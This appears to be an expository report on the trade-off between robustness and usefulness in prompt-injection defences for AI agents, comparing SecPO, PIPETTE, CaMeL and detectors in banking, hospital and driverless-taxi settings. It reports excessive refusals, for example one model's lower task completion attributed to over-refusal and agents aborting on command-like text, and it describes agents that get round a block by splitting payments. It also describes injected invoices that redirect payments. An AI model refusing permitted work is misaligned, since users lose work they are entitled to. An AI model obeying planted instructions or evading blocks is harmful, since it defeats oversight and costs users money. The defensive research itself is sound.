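*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classifier has to answer yes or no from two kinds of evidence. One main feature, which is either +1 or −1, points to the right answer 95% of the time. The other evidence is many weak features, each a noisy number that averages slightly above zero when the answer is yes and slightly below when it is no.

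A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. Suppose 10,000 features each have a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the correct answer, and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. It gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, more often than the main feature does.

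An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that average from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then indicate the wrong answer as reliably as they indicated the right one before, while the main feature has barely changed.

The limit on accuracy follows from counting how often the main feature conflicts with the weak features. In ordinary data, this happens in the 5% of cases where the main feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of cases, so even if all its mistakes are in conflicting cases, it follows the main feature in at most one conflict out of five. The attack creates conflicts that look the same as these in the 95% of cases where the main feature is right. The classifier again follows the main feature at most one time in five, so it gets at most 95% × 1/5, or 19%, of the attacked cases right.

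The general form of the theorem is

accuracy under attack ≤ [ p / (1 − p) ] × δ

where p is the accuracy of the main feature and δ is the classifier's error rate on ordinary data. With p = 95%, the factor is 19. An ordinary accuracy of 96% allows up to 76% under attack, and 95% allows 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the main feature alone. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

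*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In a simplified version with two features, the main feature of a yes case wrongly points to no, and the attacker changes the other feature to point to no as well. Most cases with those values really are no, so it is hard to call the classifier's answer a mistake. The bank agent can face the same situation if a thief forges an invoice that matches the builder's in everything except the account number. Nothing in the text shows which invoice is genuine, so someone has to telephone the builder.

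### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right, but that are close enough to the line between yes and no for an attacker to flip the answer. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier misjudges 50 of 1,000 payments and an attacker could flip its answer on another 100, its natural error is 5%, its boundary error is 10%, and its robust error is 15%.

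An extreme example shows how the two parts can conflict. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer alternates between yes and no in strips as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within reach of a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers yes has a natural error of 50%. Its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible, because no change to the input affects its answer. Similarly, the agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless.

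The training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this split, TRADES, minimises

average of { φ( f(x) · y ) + max over allowed x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) }

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, positive for yes and negative for no, and y is +1 or −1 for the right answer. The input x′ is an attacked version of x, and φ is a loss that shrinks as the number inside it grows. The first term is small when the answer is right, and the second is small when the attack doesn't change the answer. The developer chooses λ, and a larger value favours accuracy over robustness. In the strips example, training tends towards the perfect classifier as λ grows and towards the one that always answers yes as λ shrinks.

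The training method also matters, not just the choice of λ. Zhang and colleagues reached about 57% accuracy under attack in a setting where a group of earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. A trade-off that a developer measures may therefore come from the limits of one training method.

### When the classes are far enough apart

In both constructed examples, the attacker can make a yes look like a no. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real photographs from different classes differ too much for this. If every possible picture of a cat differs from every possible picture of a dog by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest possible picture will always be right, with or without an attack. An altered cat picture will still be closer to the original than to any picture of a dog. The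 paper concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", but its measurements come from finite test sets, and it acknowledges that rarer images from different classes might lie closer together.

A proof that such a classifier exists doesn't provide a way to train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that also work on new images, and stresses how much training data this takes. More data alone may not prevent the loss of ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but that robust classifiers became less accurate than standard ones as the training set grew.

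Neither theory was written for agents, but agents also face the question of how separable legitimate and malicious inputs are. An instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger has nothing to do with paying a bill, so a good model can learn to tell the two apart. A genuine notice that the buyer must log in first and a fake notice that demands an extra fee are much more alike.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals for a defence. The first is for the agent to ignore a planted instruction. The second is to process the instruction as data without obeying it, as a translator would. The third and most demanding is to follow an outside instruction only when it is consistent with the user's request. SecPO's training targets the first goal. The researchers consider the third an open problem, because an instruction can be relevant to the user's task even though the user didn't authorise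 it. The third goal matters most for flexibility, since an agent that can't meet it must either obey some attackers or ignore some useful guidance.

### What training costs an agent

He and colleagues also measured benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks when they compared the three automated attackers. In the table, "imitation" is the supervised training described earlier. The last column shows results for PIPETTE's full training method, which they applied only to PIPETTE's own attacks.

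| Model and source of attacks | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | PIPETTE's full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 40.2% | 35.1% | 29.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | – |
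| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 61.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 64.9% |

In the first row, reinforcement learning reduced the number of completed tasks from 39 to 29, and imitation reduced it to 15. With only 97 tasks, chance could explain part of the drop of ten, but not the drop of 24. All eight combinations with the two older attackers lost utility, so chance is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that SecPO caused no noticeable loss in performance on nine benchmarks with Qwen3.6-27B. The model's average score on six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. After training, it completed 88 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, up from 87, and 43 of AgentDyn's 60, the same as before.

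The ninth benchmark, DTaP, measures how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack. That rate rose from 65.8% to 74.5%, a real benefit, but it gives little evidence about whether training hurts performance when there is no attack. The AgentDyn result is also imprecise. With 60 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model runs from 58.6% to 82.5%, so the test could easily miss a five-point loss.

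### Why the losses differ

The choice of test tasks explains part of the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues used only the six tests that involve no agent tasks. Meta-SecAlign, the older defence, showed no loss on those tests either, averaging 47.3% compared with 46.9% for the undefended model. But when He and colleagues gave the same model agent tasks, it completed 29.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 40.2% without it. A model can therefore stay as good at answering exam questions while getting worse at completing tasks with tools. It is unknown whether SecPO's Llama model has the same problem.

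The training method also affects how many tasks a model completes. On the same attacks from PIPETTE, Llama completed 29.9% of tasks after imitation and 41.2% after PIPETTE's full method. He and colleagues suggest that imitation gives the model no feedback when it strays from the recorded run, so it may learn to abort whenever a document contains a sentence that sounds like a command. In their tests, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of tasks with the reward for individual words and 60.8% without it, which suggests that this part of the method restored utility.

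SecPO's new loss probably doesn't explain why it preserved utility, because the older preference loss did about as well. Llama models trained on the searched attacks averaged 47.1% across the six tests with the older loss and 47.5% with the new one. Both losses keep the trained model's behaviour close to that of the undefended model, which may be enough to prevent large drops in utility.

Changing only the source of the attacks also had a large effect. Imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks left Llama completing 15.5% of tasks, and imitation on PIPETTE's left it completing 29.9%, although the two collections were of similar size (1,671 and 2,112 injections). The kind of attack can matter even more. An extreme example is the fast variant that Chen and colleagues found ineffective, which alters Llama's internal representation of words. In one version, increasing the attacker's search from five steps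 to ten lowered the success rate of static attacks from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 45.2% to 25.9%. Ordinary template attacks produced a model that was better on both counts, with an attack success rate of 1.8% and a score of 46.7%. Comparing only the five-step and ten-step models would therefore exaggerate how much general ability must be given up for robustness.

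Model size alone doesn't explain the losses, since Qwen3-4B lost less than the larger Llama. How well a model performs agent tasks before training may be a better predictor. After Meta-SecAlign training, Llama completed ten fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in He and colleagues' tests, while the far more capable Qwen3.6-27B completed only two fewer in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Measurements of the same defence can differ by as much as measurements of different defences. Both groups tested the training method SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B. He and colleagues found that it reduced AgentDojo utility from 93.8% to 84.5%, whereas Chen and colleagues, who had the model reason step by step, measured 92.8% without it and 93.8% with it. A developer should therefore measure the effect on utility in the configuration they will deploy, using tasks like those the agent will perform.

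### Limits placed around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and restrict what it can do. The simplest restriction is to remove tools. Removing a bank agent's transfer function prevents it from sending money to a thief, but also from paying a builder. A list of approved payees is less drastic because it blocks only payments to new recipients.

CaMeL, published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with rules about data. For the builder's invoice, it works roughly as follows:

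1. A privileged model, which sees only the customer's request, writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and make one transfer.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns those two values.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against rules that the developer has written.

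An injection in the invoice can't add a second transfer, because the program was finished before anyone opened the file. It might still cause the quarantined model to return the thief's account number, and the program would then pay the thief. Only the rules can prevent this, for example by requiring that the account number come from the customer or a list of past payees. Such a rule also blocks the first payment to a new builder until the customer confirms it.

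He et al. ran CaMeL and several other defences against five static attacks on AgentDojo. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard and PIGuard are text filters. MELON runs the task a second time with the user's request hidden, to check whether the agent still takes the same actions.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
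| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 63.9% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 64.9% | 57.9% |

The agent completed only four fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with CaMeL than without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, CaMeL completed one more task than the undefended model and cut attack success from 13.5% to 1.3%. By these figures, a fixed plan gives strong protection with little loss in task completion.

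The filters don't appear to hinder the agent on ordinary tasks, but they do when it is under attack. A filter discards the whole of any document it flags, including the part the user needs. With PromptGuard, the agent finished only about a quarter of the users' tasks under attack, far fewer than with no defence. An attacker who wants to stop a company from paying its bills could therefore plant an obvious injection in each invoice so that the filter discards it. Benign utility doesn't reflect this weakness because it is measured without attacks.

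PIPETTE has the best figure in every column, but its developers ran the comparison, and static attacks are a weak test of any trained model. Some defences also slow the agent down. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an average run took 4.0 seconds with no defence, 3.5 with PIPETTE, 10.1 with MELON and 21.5 with DataSentinel, another detector.

### Which tasks a fixed plan loses

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, as noted in the first section. All of AgentDyn's tasks require replanning, but in different ways, and some are much harder to complete with a fixed plan than others.

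A plan can easily include a placeholder for a value that isn't known yet. In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, an account holds $1,810 and the agent finds an electricity bill for $156.90. It leaves enough to cover the bill and sends the remaining $1,653.10 to a friend. A program that does this subtraction could be written before either number is known.

A plan can also include a choice, provided the request mentions it. In another task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of the shoes she bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The program needs only an "if" statement to handle this. But the rating comes from a web page, and someone who can edit the page could trigger a purchase by lowering it. A strict rule that outside data must not determine whether the agent spends money would prevent this, but it would also make the task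 impossible. He and colleagues point out that CaMeL can block a legitimate tool call when its values, or the decision to make it, depend on outside data.

The hardest case is when a task needs a step that nobody could foresee from the request. For example, the bank might ask for a one-time code before it completes the transfer to the friend. A plan written from the request alone may not include a step for fetching the code, in which case the task fails. Letting the privileged model read the bank's message and revise the plan would solve the problem, but it would also let an attacker's message influence the plan.

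Training doesn't have to make a model fail these tasks. The SecPO model bought a better-rated pair of shoes for $80.49 and completed the transfer, including the code. But training that makes a model too suspicious can produce a rigid agent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 both completed 93.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, but on AgentDyn Claude completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers attribute much of Claude's lower score to excessive refusals. Claude was much harder to attack, though. Only 2.2% of the DTaP attacks succeeded against it, about a tenth of the rate for GPT-5.5.

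This suggests that the bank use different designs for different tasks. Paying a known supplier follows the same steps every month, so an agent with a fixed plan can do it almost as well as a flexible one. Resolving a disputed refund needs a more flexible agent that can react to what it reads. The bank could offset the added risk with tighter limits on how much money that agent can move.

### An alternative instead of a refusal

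When a safeguard flags an action as too risky, it can offer the agent a safer alternative instead of ending the task, such as saving a payment as a draft for the customer to approve. With Hempel and colleagues' monitor, the agent completed about twice as many ordinary tasks when the monitor held doubtful actions for review as when it refused them.

A refusal that gives the agent no reason or next step may lead it to give up or look for another way to reach the same goal, such as splitting one large payment into several small ones. Explaining the limit and naming a permitted action makes both less likely.

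An agent trained to ignore instructions in tool outputs may also ignore the alternative that a safeguard offers when it blocks an action, so the safeguard should send the alternative through a channel that the agent treats as trusted. The alternative must be harmless even if an attacker triggers it deliberately. If every blocked transfer becomes a draft, a thief can attempt a transfer just to create the draft and hope that a hurried customer approves it.

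### When a defence pays for itself

A trade-off becomes a decision once both sides have a price. Suppose a defence lowers the share of tasks the bank agent completes by 7 percentage points, each completed task is worth €5, and the defence lowers the attack success rate by 30 points. If one task in 10,000 is under attack, then in 10,000 tasks:

- The defence loses about 700 tasks, worth €3,500.
- It prevents 0.3 successful attacks on average.

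The defence therefore pays once a successful attack costs more than €3,500 / 0.3, or about €11,700. The general formula is

break-even loss = (c × v) / (q × s)

where c is the share of tasks lost, v the value of a task, q the share of tasks under attack and s the reduction in the attack success rate.

The result depends heavily on q, which is usually the least certain figure. If one task in 1,000 is under attack, the break-even loss falls to about €1,170. Conversely, if the typical theft is €1,200, the defence pays for itself only when attackers target at least about one task in 1,000.

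These invented figures are close to some measured ones. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 9.3 points and that of the stronger search by 40 points. With the same €5 and one attack in 10,000, it breaks even when a theft loses about €11,600. PIPETTE lowered the two rates by one point and 65 points, so it breaks even at about €790. If Chen and colleagues are right that SecOPD doesn't reduce performance on ordinary tasks, it is worth using however small the thefts are. A better training method can therefore change the answer more than a more careful weighing of the trade-off.

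The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. When the agent hands a task back, the customer can still pay the bill herself, but a mistake that nobody notices may cost far more than €5. Benign utility counts both as failures, so the bank has to check which kind the defence produces.

The attack rate also depends on the defence, since thieves prefer easy targets and copy what works. Chen and colleagues estimated that automated search cost the attacker an average of $0.88 per successful attack against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B and $34.90 against the SecPO version, not counting failed attacks. A thief who expects €1,200 would pay either amount for a success, but he would also have to pay for the failed attacks, and most attacks against SecPO failed.

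### When refusing does harm

The bank weighs a small, certain cost against a large, rare one. In the hospital, an unfinished task can injure patients, as a successful attack can. With the same percentages, the defence leaves about 2,300 medication orders undone for every successful attack it prevents, so it is worth having only if one such attack does more harm than all those missing orders combined.

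Whether the defence is worthwhile depends mainly on what happens to the orders the agent doesn't complete. If the agent immediately passes each one to a pharmacist who has time to handle it, most patients wait a few extra minutes and the defence is probably worthwhile. If the agent gives up silently, a single missing order could do as much harm as an attack. A hospital can therefore improve the trade-off without changing the model, by making every refusal visible and assigning someone to act on it.

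The hospital can also vary the strictness by the kind of order, as it does with alarm thresholds. In emergency treatment, a wrong order and a late one can both be fatal, so the system should call a clinician at once when it blocks an order, instead of putting the order in a queue.

For the taxi, refusing usually means stopping or declining a manoeuvre. A needless stop on a quiet street annoys the passenger, but one on a fast road may cause a collision. If a defence caused 2,300 needless stops for each attack it prevented, and one such stop in 1,000 led to a crash, there would be more than two crashes per attack prevented. The defence could still be worthwhile if an attack did much more harm than a typical crash, as it would if the same trick worked on every car running the same software. But shared software can also make a whole fleet overcautious, as happened when Waymo's cars waited at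 dead traffic signals.

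## Reusing a safeguard in another domain

A safeguard that works well in a bank may do harm in a hospital or on a road, even if its software stays the same. The three domains differ in ways that affect every part of the design.

| | Hospital agent | Bank agent | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Few outsiders gain from a wrong order, so error is the larger threat | Thieves, constantly, who copy whatever works | Mostly pranksters and protesters, who may want the car to stop |
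| What counts as normal | Depends on the patient, the ward and the hospital | Depends on the customer, the month and the tax year | Depends on the city, the season and the weather |
| How fast harm comes | Minutes to hours | Seconds | A second or less |
| When staff learn the true outcome | Days later, if at all, because illness can cause the same harm | Days or weeks later, when a customer complains | At once after a crash, but never for most near misses |
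| Is stopping safe? | For a limited time, if someone reviews the order | Usually | Only in a suitable place |

### The assumptions that break

Adversarial training methods such as SecAlign and SecPO depend on marking which text to trust, which is easy for the bank's invoices. A hospital's referral letter also comes from outside, but it may contain an important instruction, such as stopping a blood thinner before surgery. The taxi has to obey temporary road signs and police officers, which are part of the scene it observes. If its designers marked the whole scene as untrusted, the taxi would ignore a road closure.

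Builders set a detector's threshold for a particular range of normal scores and rate of failure, both of which change with the domain. To retrain the detector, they also need true outcomes. A bank learns about most thefts within weeks, but in a hospital, responding to an alarm can change the outcome. If staff treat a flagged patient and she recovers, the records may look the same as after a false alarm.

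The fail-safe mechanism is suitable only where a delay does little harm. A bank can hold a payment for four hours, but under international guidelines, doctors should give antibiotics within an hour when they suspect septic shock, so holding that treatment for four hours could kill the patient. The mechanism also relies on attackers not wanting to trigger it. A thief gains nothing when the bank holds his payment, but in San Francisco in 2023, activists disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which made the cars stop as designed.

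Al-Refai and colleagues explain that ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated vehicles, stresses that developers should define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions a system is built for. The system should detect when it has left those conditions and fall back safely. By this standard, a detector built for a bank would be outside its domain as soon as it was used in a hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

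The best-known example of poor transfer is a model that scores each hospital inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is sold by Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records. The model monitors patients instead of an agent, but it works like an anomaly detector because it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Epic developed the original version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

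In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It flagged only 183 septic patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group an alarm could have helped most.

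Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers had used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria. A hospital that relied only on the published AUROC would not have known that it was measured against a different definition.

Performance also varied between hospitals and over time. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.73 in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*, although all nine hospitals belonged to one network. When Covid-19 changed the mix of patients at 24 hospitals already using the model in 2020, the share of patients who triggered an alarm rose from 9% to 21%, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues,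 2021). Michigan switched its alarms off in April 2020.

In a later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the model provided information that clinicians didn't already have. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, the model did little better than guessing. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a test. These signs depend on local habits, so they are a poor basis for a model shared by many hospitals.

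Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The results above are for the original version and don't show how well a locally trained one performs. A hospital that follows the advice is building its own detector from a shared design, so it needs to run its own test.

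### Injection detectors on unfamiliar text

Detectors that screen text for prompt injection show a similar pattern. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. The usual test, which holds back some texts from every dataset, gave an AUROC of 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B. When Fomin instead held back one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a harmless text above an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

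The average covers large differences between datasets. On the six datasets that came with an official test set, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 points when the classifier had not trained on data from the same source.

Fomin attributes much of the fall to shortcuts. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A detector can do well on these 11 by recognising the source. If all the harmless emails in its training data come from one company, it may learn that this company's style is safe. However, the gap was also large on datasets that mixed both kinds of text, so one-sided datasets can't fully explain it. Several standard remedies, including giving some samples more weight, didn't close the gap.

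*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on text from several fields and found two kinds of failure. A detector built on DistilBERT, a small language model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code, although it caught nearly all of them elsewhere. A simpler detector based on word frequencies still caught as many attacks in legal text, but it also flagged 25.2% of the harmless legal prompts. Staff would soon notice the false alarms because legitimate work would stop, but they might not notice the missed attacks until one succeeded.

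High scores on familiar data did not reveal such problems. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own test set wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts the researchers took from public collections. These prompts concerned security and were meant to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But a bank's customers also write about fraud and passwords, and a detector must tell their questions from attacks.

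Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained themselves, with five training runs for each architecture. No threshold achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of the harmless prompts from outside. The lowest false-alarm rates averaged 23% to 28%. The best threshold for familiar data also varied between training runs, from 0.01 to 0.904 for one architecture, so a threshold chosen for one run could be useless for another.

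The researchers also added harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they had curated, but many remained on prompts from public collections. They did not test whether training on examples from those collections would help more. Until someone does, a hospital has reason to doubt a detector if its builder invented all the harmless referral letters used to test it.

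### Detectors for trajectories and roads

A detector that reads an agent's whole run may transfer better, at least for some purposes. Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD on mathematics, reasoning, programming and web tasks, then tested it on simulated household tasks, which were not in its training data.

| Detector on household tasks | F1 | Correct location of the error |
|---|---|---|
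| Untrained model | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the other four fields | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Trained on household tasks too | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Leaving out the household tasks hardly changed the detector's ability to detect that an error had occurred, but it reduced its accuracy in locating the error by 14 points. The transferred detector could work for an agent that only needs to stop, but an agent that returns to the last good step and tries again would often return to the wrong step.

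This was a mild test, though, because Liu and colleagues generated the errors in all five fields with the same procedure. The household runs therefore contained the same kinds of error as the other fields. A detector moved from a bank to a hospital would also have to catch new kinds of error, such as a correct dose given to the wrong patient. The researchers also held out only one field.

Tests that include only failures can make a safeguard seem to transfer better than it does. Advani's Trajectory Guard did well on failures from two outside collections, but those tests included no normal runs, so it may have flagged whatever looked unfamiliar. An earlier version of the detector, which checked only whether a plan fitted its task, did worse when runs were written in different formats.

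Driving software can make errors when it is used in a different country. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined software that locates other cars from laser scans. Software trained on German streets did much worse on American ones, mainly because American cars are bigger and the software had learned the size of German ones. Correcting for the average size of local cars recovered much of the loss. This remedy is also relevant to anomaly detection because it used a small amount of local data to correct one specific assumption. Few transfer problems have such a convenient cause, and correcting an average would not have fixed how Waymo's cars responded to a flooded lane.

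### From one kind of attack to another

A new domain can also bring new kinds of attack, and training against one kind may not help against another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers against particular kinds of alteration and tested them with 32 attacks of five kinds. Training against one kind sometimes made a classifier more robust to another, sometimes didn't help, and sometimes made it weaker.

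Training against several kinds of change at once has its own limits. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in one simple setting no classifier can be as robust to two kinds of change together as it could be to either alone. They also trained classifiers of handwritten digits against three kinds of small change at once, but these classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. The standard searches used to find attacks during training had produced weak ones, so the classifiers had learned to defeat the searches without becoming robust.

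Language models show smaller signs of the same problem. When Chen and colleagues replaced the older loss with SecPO's on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 8.7% to 5.8%, but that of another attack, which imitates the hidden markers between messages, rose from 9.7% to 10.6%. SecPO's large gains against automated search therefore didn't extend to every method. Both attacks need access to the model's internals, which an attacker usually has only for openly released models.

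### The same agent in finance and medicine

An agent's resistance to attack can also depend on the domain. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the DTaP benchmark and reports tests of eight combinations of model and agent software. The table gives the success rates of attacks planted in the agent's tools, instructions or data.

| Agent software and model | Finance | Medicine | All 14 fields |
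|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.2% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 65.9% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 47.2% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 62.1% | 28.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | 49.1% | 55.7% |

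A bank that tested the first agent on financial tasks would find it fairly secure, but the agent obeyed about half of the medical attacks, so a hospital could not rely on the bank's test. Seven of the eight agents did worse in medicine than in finance, but the gap varied too much for a fixed correction to convert one rate into the other.

The attacks differ between the fields, so some of the gap may come from stronger medical attacks rather than weaker agents. The researchers observed that agents often ignored even obvious injections in payment and shopping services, perhaps because moving money is clearly sensitive. A request to change a diagnosis may look more like part of the agent's normal work.

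### A defence that did transfer

SecPO is the best evidence that a safeguard can work in fields its training never covered. Its training included no agent tasks, yet only 7.6% of the 1,838 DTaP attacks across 12 fields succeeded against it, compared with 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign.

SecPO kept its advantage on difficult kinds of attack. In 481 cases, the attacker tried to change something central to the user's task, such as a diagnosis or a safety condition. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO, 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign and 58.8% against the undefended model. In one medical case, an injection called for an unnecessary and expensive test. The Meta-SecAlign agent ordered an MRI scan, while the SecPO agent reached a diagnosis without it. In another 123 cases, the attacker planted injections in several places at once and succeeded four times against SecPO and 41 times against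 Meta-SecAlign.

SecPO's training used only text, so the earlier tests with instructions written into images also showed transfer. The trained model could still read images for legitimate work, answering 95.2% of questions about scanned documents correctly, compared with 96.0% before training.

The DTaP attacks were fixed in advance and optimised against a different agent, so these results don't show how well SecPO would withstand an attacker who adapts to it in a medical setting. Chen and colleagues also give no separate rates for medicine or finance. If the 12 fields had equal numbers of cases, each would have about 153, and all 140 successful attacks could in principle fall in one field, making up 91% of its cases. This is unlikely, but the first row of the previous table shows that an average can hide large differences.

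The hospital should also expect an above-average attack success rate. A 12.3% success rate means that about 59 of the 481 attacks closest to the user's task worked, which leaves 81 successes among the other 1,357, or 6%. Attacks that try to alter a dose or a diagnosis are therefore about twice as likely to work as the rest.

### Why some safeguards transfer

The strength of SecPO's training attacks explains more of its success on DTaP than its general training data does. When the researchers changed only the injections in the training set of SecOPD, a different training method, replacing them with SecPO's stronger ones, the share of DTaP attacks that succeeded fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. General training data can't explain SecPO's success, because Meta-SecAlign was trained on the same collection of instructions and did poorly on DTaP. Nobody has tested the older loss on DTaP with the same strong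 training attacks, so it is unknown how much SecPO's loss adds there.

A plausible reason is that weak attacks let the model take shortcuts. It can defeat a few fixed templates by recognising their phrasing, just as Fomin's detectors could recognise a dataset. When the attacks vary and keep improving, the model has to learn a rule that works against all of them, and the most useful one is not to follow instructions in the data channel. This rule applies equally to invoices, web pages and images, provided the designers have marked the channel correctly. The DTaP test met this condition, because the researchers put everything an attacker could alter into the untrusted channel.

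Less of a detector can be reused, because even one that ranks cases well needs a threshold suited to local behaviour. TrajAD did well on unseen tasks partly because the errors were of familiar kinds. Epic's model did badly partly because both its target and the clues it used depended on the hospitals where it was developed. The fail-safe mechanism is the least reusable, since the safe state depends on the physical setting and the people in it. The idea of holding an action carries over, but the time limit on the hold has to be set for the ward.

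Al-Refai and colleagues are more optimistic about reuse. They regard the trustworthiness of agents in power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks as one problem that each field describes in its own terms, and call for a common framework similar to the graded certification used in aviation. The evidence above is compatible with a common procedure for testing safeguards, but it gives little support for accepting one domain's test results in another.

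### Moving a safeguard step by step

Suppose the hospital wants to reuse the bank's model, detector and holding mechanism for its medication agent. The first step is to list the failures that matter there, such as a wrong dose, the wrong patient or a missing order. Each failure needs a signal that could reveal it, a safe state and a longest acceptable wait. This list may already reveal gaps. For example, the bank's detector examines actions, so it can't detect an order that the agent failed to place. The hospital needs an extra check for that, and a rule that sends an urgent antibiotic order to a clinician immediately instead of queuing it.

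The second step is to run the safeguards silently. The detector scores every order and records the alarms it would have raised, but nobody sees them. Staff who saw the alarms might check flagged orders more carefully, which would make the detector look better than it is. Pharmacists check the orders as usual, and their decisions are the standard for judging the detector. The record should also include how long orders would have been held, particularly at night. A taxi company can test its safeguards the same way in a new city, with a human driver in control.

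The third step is to recalibrate. In an invented example, the agent drafts 400 orders a day for ten days, and pharmacists find errors in 40 of the 4,000 orders. The hospital uses the first five days to set a threshold and the last five to test it. Each half contains 1,980 correct orders and 20 wrong ones.

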